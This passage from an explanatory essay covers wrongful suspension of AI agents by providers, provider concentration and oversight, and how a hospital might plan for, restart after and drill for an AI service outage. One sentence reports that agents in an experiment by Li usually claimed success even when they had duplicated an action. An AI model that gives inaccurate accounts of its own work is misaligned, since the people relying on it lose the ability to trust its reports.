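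Mistaken bans could affect far more people. If misuse-detection software wrongly blocked one agent in 10,000, a provider with a billion agents would cut off 100,000 by mistake. Faster automatic blocking stops more harmful agents but leaves less time to catch such errors. Providers could reduce the harm by first removing only an agent's power to act. The hospital's agent could then still read its list of open orders while a person reviewed the case. Notice periods and quick appeals would help with commercial disputes but would be unsuitable during an attack.

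Most of the benefits for oversight would remain with more than one or two providers. Ten companies that keep records, share warnings and can each suspend an agent would preserve much of the control that Heim and colleagues describe, while still letting customers switch providers. Running models locally also reduces dependence on a single company, but it is much worse for safety than adding large providers, because control weakens far more when agents move to machines that no provider can monitor.

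### Planning for the interruption

No arrangement of providers prevents every outage, so organisations also need to plan how they will work during one. The FCA told firms in October 2026 to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. MPs on the Treasury Committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests in January, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*.

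A good plan first identifies the work that can wait. The hospital can postpone price comparisons, supplier reviews and orders for office furniture, and order only the supplies that patients will need within two days. That might be a tenth of the usual work, which a few people can manage. Part of it needs no AI, since a fixed reordering program like the one described earlier can run on the hospital's own server throughout the outage.

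Staff have to do the rest, so they need suppliers' telephone numbers, current stock levels and the authority to spend money, in a form that doesn't depend on the failed service. A contact list stored in a cloud mailbox is no use when the mailbox is down. Buyers also lose their skills if they never buy anything, so a hospital could have them place some orders by hand every month, although this would reduce the labour saved by using an agent.

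The riskiest moment may come when the service returns. Agents may resume with out-of-date records, and people will have placed orders by telephone that no agent knows about. A careful restart could go like this:

1. Let the agents read but not act.
2. Enter the orders that staff placed during the outage.
3. Compare the hospital's list of open orders with each supplier's own list.
4. Close the orders that match, and have a person settle any that appear on only one list or might still be in progress.
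5. Restore the power to act to a small group of agents first, starting with the most urgent work, and then to the rest in stages.

The comparison in the third step should use the supplier's records, because agents in Li's experiment usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. Much of the comparison needs only ordinary software. In the earlier example of a company with 1,500 unfinished actions, checking each by hand took 250 hours. If a program could settle 90 per cent by matching order numbers, staff could check the remaining 150 in 25 hours. The staged restart in the last step also spares the provider a sudden rush of postponed work.

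Drills show whether these measures work. Netflix runs the best-known ones among technology companies. Its Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond, and a larger exercise simulates the loss of a whole Amazon region. In September 2015, ten years before the outage described earlier, Amazon's DynamoDB service failed in Northern Virginia. Netflix, which had already practised for the loss of a region, reported only a brief disruption and credited its exercises. Its account isn't a controlled comparison, and an interruption matters less when streaming films than when ordering medicine.

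A hospital could start more gently by blocking its purchasing agent's access to the model for one afternoon, with extra stock on the shelves. It could measure how long staff take to notice and to place the first urgent order by hand, and how many orders are still unexplained the next morning. Later drills could block the sign-in service, or return errors after orders have gone through. Those faults are harder to prepare for than a model that stops answering, and testing only the easy fault could leave the hospital overconfident.
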